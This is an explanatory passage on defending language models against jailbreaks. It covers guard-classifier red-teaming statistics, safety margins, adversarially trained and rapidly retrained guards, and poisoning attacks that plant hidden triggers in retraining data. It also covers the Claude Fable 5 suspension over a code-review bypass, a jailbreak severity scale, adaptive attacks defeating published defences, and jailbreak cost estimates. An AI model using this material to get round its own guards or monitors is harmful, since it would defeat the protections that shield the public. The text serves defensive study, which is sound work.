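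Paid red-teamers attacked all four designs. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. It lists each design's cost relative to the earlier two-guard design.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
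| Separate input and output guards | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about 1/40 as much as the exchange classifier and about 1/28 as much as the design Anthropic started from. Refusals fell less than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from that year, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

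The evidence on robustness is weaker because successful attacks were rare. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and there would be one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, though the bounty's rules changed between tests.

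No one found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The paid red-teamers had also found none for the two-stage classifiers, but experts outside the programme later found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues measured how often the new system would have refused live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the example with 10 million requests, it would send 550,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse 5,000. Even if the system caught all 100 malicious requests, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Mistaken refusals this rare are a small nuisance to users, but the company would be wrong to ban an account over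 a single alarm.

### The safety margin

Developers sometimes deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin in the guards around Claude Fable 5. The guards allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless.

Suppose a guard classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, dangerous requests score at least 0.8, and the developer sets the blocking threshold at 0.5. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers scores by 0.2, harmless requests that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7 will pass, but the classifier will still block the dangerous ones, which now score at least 0.6. With the threshold at 0.8, the same wording would let through nearly all the dangerous requests.

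Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The margin protects only against small breaches. In the example, a trick that lowered scores by more than 0.3 would start to let dangerous requests through, and a trick that worked better on dangerous requests than on harmless ones could bypass the margin altogether.

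The rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity guard show where the margin falls in practice. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the guard should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits. Security professionals do this legitimately, but the guard blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts.
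- Low-risk dual use, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. The guard allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- Benign use, such as debugging, which the guard should allow.

When Anthropic retrained this guard in June 2026 to stop one reported technique, the new version blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

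The biology guard, by contrast, blocked almost every question about biology at launch and passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company rewrote the guard's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the guard and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

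In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Users can now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

In the revision, Anthropic made the guard better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones and narrowed the margin. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. The update clearly made the model more useful, but its effect on safety is harder to judge because Anthropic gives no figures for how many harmful requests the new guard misses or how well it resists jailbreaks with the smaller margin.

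### Guards trained against an attacker

A constitution covers the cases its authors think of. An attacker model can also be used to find the guard's mistakes, as in the joint training of attackers and defenders. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard called DuoGuard this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. They started with about 2 million labelled examples, 81% of them in English. A generator model rewrites each example in English, French, German or Spanish, and the new text is meant to keep the original label. Training rewards the generator for texts that the guard misclassifies. The researchers then add those texts to the data and retrain the guard from scratch.

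The two models play this game:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The guard's parameters are $\theta$ and the generator's are $\phi$. The first term is the guard's average loss on the texts $\tilde{x}$ that the generator writes, which is large when the guard gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second term is a penalty that grows as the generator $p_\phi$ drifts from its original version $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. This is the same min-max problem as in image recognition, except that the penalty replaces a fixed set of allowed changes.

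Deng and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\beta$ the two players converge to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, which real networks can't do, and that the labels are correct. But a generator could earn a reward by turning a harmful text into a harmless one, since the guard's correct answer would then count as a mistake. Filtering the generated texts should limit this problem if the filter is accurate.

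DuoGuard, which has 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an $F_1$ of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. It was also more than three times as fast, but it scored lower on two of the six tests, including XSTest (82.3 against 88.4).

The generator was most useful where the original data was scarce. Only 13% of the new texts in the first round were in English, and the guard's scores improved most in Spanish and German. Searching for the guard's mistakes therefore filled a gap in the training data that nobody had to identify first. However, all six tests were fixed collections, and nobody adapted an attack to DuoGuard. The results show better coverage of ordinary harmful text but are little evidence of how well the guard would withstand a determined attacker.

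### Learning from a few examples

Written rules and an attacker model will miss some attacks, so developers also need a way to learn from those that succeed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a guard could learn from a single example. They assumed that the developer couldn't stop a new jailbreak the first time but could recognise it afterwards.

Peng and colleagues used six published jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its inputs. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful attack. A language model summarised the strategy behind it and then wrote new prompts that used the same strategy for other harmful purposes, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. They call this step proliferation. It makes many versions of a known attack, whereas an automated red team looks for new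 kinds.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 of these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from WildChat. They then adjusted the classifier's threshold so that it refused as often as before on the training data, which kept over-refusal from inflating the results.

The success rate of attacks that used the same strategies for new purposes fell more than 240-fold. The researchers also altered each strategy, for example by changing the encoding, and the success rate of these versions fell more than 15-fold. The gap between the two figures roughly measures how much an attacker gains by changing a known technique.

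Peng and colleagues tried four other ways to use the same examples. One was a set of text patterns written by a language model, which also cut the success rate of the original attacks more than 15-fold but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the fine-tuned guard did. The fine-tuned guard also benefited most from extra variants. Its average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% when it was trained only on repeated copies of the observed attack, and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at writing variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently.

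The altered attacks existed before the defence did, so the test didn't include an attacker who had studied the new guard. The small rise in refusals also makes the defence look slightly better than it is, because the researchers measured it on WildChat, the source of their harmless training prompts. With this approach, the first few attacks will succeed. That is tolerable for spam or fraud, where each failure does limited damage, but the approach is a poor sole defence if one answer could help to cause a disaster.

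### Retraining in production

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has updated its commercial guard in a similar way since April 2026. A person confirms a new threat and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. For gambling, Ming and colleagues pair requests for betting help with requests for material that discourages betting, so the guard can't succeed by blocking everything about gambling.

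They found that on an unfamiliar threat, a guard tends either to block too many harmless requests or to miss too many harmful ones. The original guard caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it missed more than half of the harmful requests. The system therefore runs the current guard eight times on each new example and keeps every example the guard classifies wrongly or inconsistently, plus a sample of the easy ones. After retraining, the guard caught 98% of the harmful role-play prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

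Each round of training starts from the untrained base model and uses the examples kept from all earlier rounds, which prevents the guard from losing earlier defences as it learns new ones. The guard's score on the first threat, requests written in classical Chinese, rose from 73 to 97 and was still 96 five rounds later.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little written material, because the models that generate the training examples are weak in such languages too.

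The repairs carried over to other people's versions of the same technique. The final guard scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks reproduced from published methods. The repairs carried over much less to new techniques. One of the study's six threats disguised requests in mathematical notation. The original guard scored 58 on it, and five rounds of training on other threats raised the score only to 69. Training on the technique itself raised it to 97. Fast retraining shortened this guard's exposure to each new attack but did little to protect it from the next one.

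A fast update also helps only if something triggers it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that retrains itself when inputs look unlike its training data. The guard learned new jailbreaks in a median of two update steps, although some encodings and languages took longer. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation, it never started an update, because the text looked ordinary. The security vendor Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from its customers.

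Some guards adapt to new attacks without retraining. The guard in *From static to adaptive* (2025) stores a model's internal signals for each new attack and compares later inputs with them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically updates its store of known attacks on a schedule, such as weekly, from public datasets and new research papers. These methods can respond very quickly, but Ming and colleagues argue that stored examples generalise poorly to variants of the attacks.

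Learning from attackers also lets them influence the guard. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses the method of Peng and colleagues in the safeguards for its more dangerous models. By corrupting 1% of the training data, Huang, Chang and colleagues could make a guard retrained with this method block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a hidden trigger. The tampered submissions were still working jailbreaks, so confirming that a reported attack is real wouldn't keep them out.

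Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to make such poisoning harder. Its system also checks every generated example against its label before training, which might catch harmless requests labelled as attacks. However, Ming and colleagues do not report testing either safeguard against deliberate poisoning.

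## From a reported attack to a deployed fix

Sangfor can train its guard on a new attack in about a day, but only after someone has found the attack, told the company and shown that it matters. Those steps can take much longer than the training. In June 2026, a dispute over how much one reported bypass mattered took Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, offline for 19 days.

### How reports reach a developer

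Some reports come from inside the company, where a developer can search real traffic for misuse as well as run automated attackers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

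With false alarms held to 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out misuse that both miss. A jailbreak that makes a request look innocent to the model might also distort its assessment. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

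A developer can only investigate conversations it has kept. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a policy that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says has real downsides with customers.

Outside researchers find other attacks but often have nowhere to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on unpublished criteria.

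Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including evidence that the model would give guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users could flag a reply but could not describe the method used to get it. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because guards can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

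Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later, so a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report. That's plausible, but a company with too few people to handle reports would also fail to reply.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies about it.

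### From report to release

The developer next tries to reproduce the attack with all its safeguards running, then decides whether the result does any harm. People often disagree about this. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of a Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't show one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute when the company that built the model also sets and applies the standard.

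If the attack is real and serious, the developer has several possible fixes. Banning an account takes effect at once, but it stops only one attacker, and others can still use the technique. Rewriting the model's instructions is nearly as quick, but attackers can often get around the new wording by rephrasing their attacks. Retraining a classifier takes longer and protects every user of the hosted model. Training the model itself is usually slowest, but it also protects copies that people download. Developers often combine these fixes, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser agent.

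The retest before release should include attacks from earlier reports as well as the new one, so each report adds cases to the test. Programmers call this regression testing because it catches regressions, or changes that break something that used to work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked.

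*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an account by Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, but fixed the code when the researchers asked it to. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in someone else's software.

Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also raised concerns, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to act. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the demand came without warning and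 with a 90-minute deadline.

That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

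The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for related requests, which are usually harder to block, or for the additional false alarms. Here, the related requests include much of what programmers ask a coding model to do every day, so a broader fix could have seriously disrupted their work.

### Was the response proportionate?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only requests in the safety margin around the dangerous ones and hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

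That description is slightly generous. Under Anthropic's published rules, exploit development is high-risk work that the guard should block, so the exploit code arguably went beyond the margin. But an attacker would have gained little from code that Haiku 4.5 could also write.

Amazon has not argued its side in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, presented the controls as temporary and said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning,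 Report Claims*.

The government's strongest argument is that the bypass might have given access to more capabilities than Amazon's report showed. Officials told Axios that they didn't see other models as comparable threats because none surpassed Mythos. Weaker models could match the results in the report, but not everything the model underneath Fable 5 could do, and a few hours wasn't long enough to establish how much of that the technique could unlock. However, thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it by the US and UK governments, had found no universal jailbreak.

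Most of the independent experts who commented thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris called its response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls. They argued that other models could review code in much the same way and that defenders needed the best tools available. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting Moussouris's post, found the episode absurd because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix (Willison, 2026).

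On the public evidence, the bypass was minor, and shutting off the model for everyone was a disproportionate response. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose. But the signatories included people at companies such as Adobe and Sophos, which have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and CAISI reportedly rated even the original safeguards highly. The government had a better case for demanding a quick investigation than for a recall.

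The critics weren't satisfied with the fix either. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because debugging is the daily work of defence and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's admission about false alarms supports her claim that the model became less useful to defenders, but it doesn't show by how much.

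The episode also changed how companies release models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

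Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors place a jailbreak on the scale by scoring it on four axes and adding the scores.

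| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
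| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon.

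Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a large gain. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add nothing and rate CJS-0. The same model behaviour rates differently in the two cases because the scale measures how much an attacker gains from it.

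Amazon's bypass would score high for discoverability, since news sites printed the wording within days. But if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the capability gain was zero and the bypass rates CJS-0 however discoverable it is. Ratings therefore depend heavily on which other models the assessors test and how hard they try to reproduce the result.

Because the baseline moves, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe whenever any company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that in May 2026, testers at the non-profit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts across several dangerous domains. A jailbreak of another model that unlocked only what DeepSeek's model already offered would add little for an attacker. A lower rating makes sense when a developer is deciding what to fix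 first, but it means CJS ratings can fall without defences improving.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because it would give the same rating to a jailbreak in a customer-service chatbot, where it is a nuisance, and in an agent that controls a company's servers, where it could be a disaster.

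Resilient Cyber also objects to model developers owning the scale, and would rather see it merged into a system from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The post's author helped found that system and discloses this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but share the worry about ownership, because a developer looks better when it rates a jailbreak as minor. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publishing how often companies overrule the expert.

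In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Moving the work to an industry body makes a common standard more likely, but developers would still grade jailbreaks of their own models.

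### How many attacks are open at once

A simple formula from queueing theory, Little's law, shows how much the speed of repair matters. If people find $\lambda$ attacks a month and each stays open for an average of $T$ months, the average number open at any time is

$$N = \lambda T.$$

Suppose people find four attacks a month and the developer takes 18 days to fix each one, which is how long the export controls on Fable 5 lasted. With a 30-day month, the average number of attacks open at once is $N = 4 \times 18/30 = 2.4$. If the attacks turn up independently and at random, the chance that none is open is $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%, so at least one is open about 91% of the time.

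Cutting the repair time to 9 days halves the average number of open attacks to 1.2. A fix that covers a whole family of attacks has the same effect if it prevents half of the later discoveries, reducing $\lambda$ to two a month. Each fix might cause a regression, and broader fixes reduce the number the developer has to make from four a month to two. They also block variants that nobody has reported. But a broad fix is more likely to block legitimate work, as the Fable 5 case suggests. Combining faster repairs with broader fixes brings the average down to 0.6, though at least one attack is still open about 45% of the time.

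The average counts every attack equally, so it doesn't show the benefit of fixing the worst ones first. Suppose one of the four monthly attacks is severe. If the developer fixes that one in 3 days and the others in 23, the average repair time is still 18 days and an average of 2.4 attacks are still open. But the average number of open severe attacks falls from 0.6 to 0.1. So a severity scale is useful even if its ratings are rough.

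The time an attack stays open should be counted from when an attacker first learns the technique. If that happens 20 days before anyone reports it, the average number of open attacks rises from 2.4 to about 5.1. Attacks that the developer can't fix matter even more because they accumulate. Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months and needed about a day of training for each, which would leave only 0.25 open on average if every fix worked. But it fixed only 14 of them. At one unfixed threat every two months, six would be open after a year.

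Suspending the model, as Anthropic did, reduces exposure to zero immediately, but legitimate users lose everything too.

### Fixes that don't spread

A known attack can keep working for a long time. FAR.AI's testers found that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without any changes. A regression test that included published attacks would have caught this before release. DeepSeek may not have run one, or may have run one and released the model anyway.

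An attack can also stay open because the report reached only one developer. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many jailbreaks work on models from several companies, yet researchers often tell only one of them. When that company fixes its model, the others don't know that theirs are still exposed. Bounty agreements can make this worse by restricting disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings, and Anthropic's bounty programme on weapons bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it's unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about a jailbreak that works on its model too.

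Developers do share some findings privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It doesn't give the number exchanged or how quickly the recipients acted on them.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of software flaws and arranged fixes among all the affected companies. Researchers keep a flaw secret for a limited period and then publish it, so no single company can bury it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at once. The main risk is a leak, since more people would have a working jailbreak before every company had fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit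 that risk by vetting the people who submit reports and keeping harmful outputs and full prompts confidential even after a fix.

In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Developers can still choose whether to respond.

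## Testing a defence with attacks it has not seen

A regression test shows whether old attacks still fail. Because the developer built the defence knowing about those attacks, the test can't show how well the defence will work against new ones. To find that out, the developer has to keep some attacks out of training, wait for new ones, or pay people to invent them.

### A ladder of tests

Tests with unseen attacks generally get harder as more of the attack is new to the defence.

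| Test | What is new | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | Only the wording, since the attacker that supplied the training attacks writes more of them | The defence learned more than a list of prompts |
| New family | The technique | Resistance extends beyond the techniques in training |
| New task or domain | The work the model is doing, or the subject of the request | Resistance carries over to settings the developer didn't train on |
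| Later attacks | Techniques that people invented after training ended | The defence handles attacks that its training data can't have contained |
| Adaptive attacker | Whatever the attacker can devise against this particular defence | An attacker with the stated budget of queries, money or time fails |

Suppose a developer trains a guard on role-play jailbreaks about malware. More malware role-plays from the same attacker model are new samples. Requests in an unfamiliar encoding belong to a new attack family, and role-plays about toxins belong to a new domain.

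New samples are easy to produce and reveal plain memorisation, but they can make a defence look much better than it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran each of two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

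With only 40 tasks, that gap could be due to chance. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four set-ups. The researchers suspect that both tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. If so, the copy defended using the more productive tool's attacks would probably have looked well protected when tested on new samples from that tool.

Withholding a whole family of attacks from training is a better test. Sangfor's guard did poorly on a withheld family that used requests in mathematical notation. But a withheld technique may not be entirely new to a language model, whose original training text can include research papers and forum posts about jailbreaks. Only an attack invented after all training ended is certain to be new, and it soon stops being new because developers train on it.

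A result against an adaptive attacker means little if the attacker's budget isn't reported. Finding no successful attack in 1,700 hours of expert work is much stronger evidence for a defence than finding none in 50 queries.

New attacks can still be weak ones, like the human attacks from the 2025 contest, all of which GPT-5.6 resisted.

### Why adaptive tests became the standard

Since the 1880s, cryptographers have assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works. A defence that works only while nobody studies it gives little protection, because a determined attacker will study it.

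Researchers working on image classifiers took years to adopt this assumption. They published defences that stopped the standard attacks, and others repeatedly broke those defences with variants of the same attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences by adapting the attack to each one. The designers of those defences had already tried adaptive tests. Passing an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the tester tried hard to break it, which the defence's designer has little reason to do.

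*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models then repeated the mistake. Most papers tested a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a generic attack program with little computing power. Part of the reason was that automated attacks on language models were still slow and unreliable, and skilled human attackers were expensive.

Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences and substantially or completely bypassed all of them, most with success rates above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

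The 12 defences were of four kinds. Three add instructions to the prompt, for example to mark which text the model should trust. Another three train the model on known attacks, including StruQ, which led a Llama model to refuse whatever came last in a prompt. The rest either filter inputs or run checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Against two of the prompting defences, a benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

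The study is a limited guide to deployed systems. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, so they don't show that a combination of defences would fail as easily. They also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day.

That's a reasonable standard for a paper that claims robustness. A company protecting a product also benefits from slowing attackers down, because each extra day of work gives it another chance to detect them through monitoring. The work an attack takes is therefore worth measuring, even if the attack would eventually succeed.

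Some later defences have been tested against adaptive attackers, but the attackers often had limited resources, and the defence's developers often ran the tests. The researchers in Zorz's account built PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made injections succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts against the trained agents. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 harder tasks, chosen because simple attacks had worked on them before training. The two figures come from different tasks, so adaptation explains only part of the gap.

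OpenAI let GPT-Red adapt to GPT-5.6, and Yang and colleagues tested their agent with two adaptive test suites. Anthropic's bounty programmes come closer to what Nasr and colleagues did, because outsiders with a financial reason to succeed spent thousands of hours trying to break one defence.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a ranking that estimates the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. Its testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because companies tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Of the 67, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 support them and consist of 21 additions to the prompt, 17 ways of converting text into another form, and 6 fixed follow-up messages.

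These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The testers tested every combination in up to three rounds, with separate results for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The first round had 8 harmful requests per domain, and a combination advanced if it worked on at least 4. The second had 24 new requests and again required success on at least half. The final round used all 72 requests in the domain, and FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

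| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |

FAR.AI also found none for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Expertise made a big difference on the weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

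The ranking is more reliable than the prices. The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, but an attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would pay to find and confirm a first jailbreak in one domain. Outside biology, their estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two methods can give very different prices for a single domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while the careful-attacker estimate is $206. All the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

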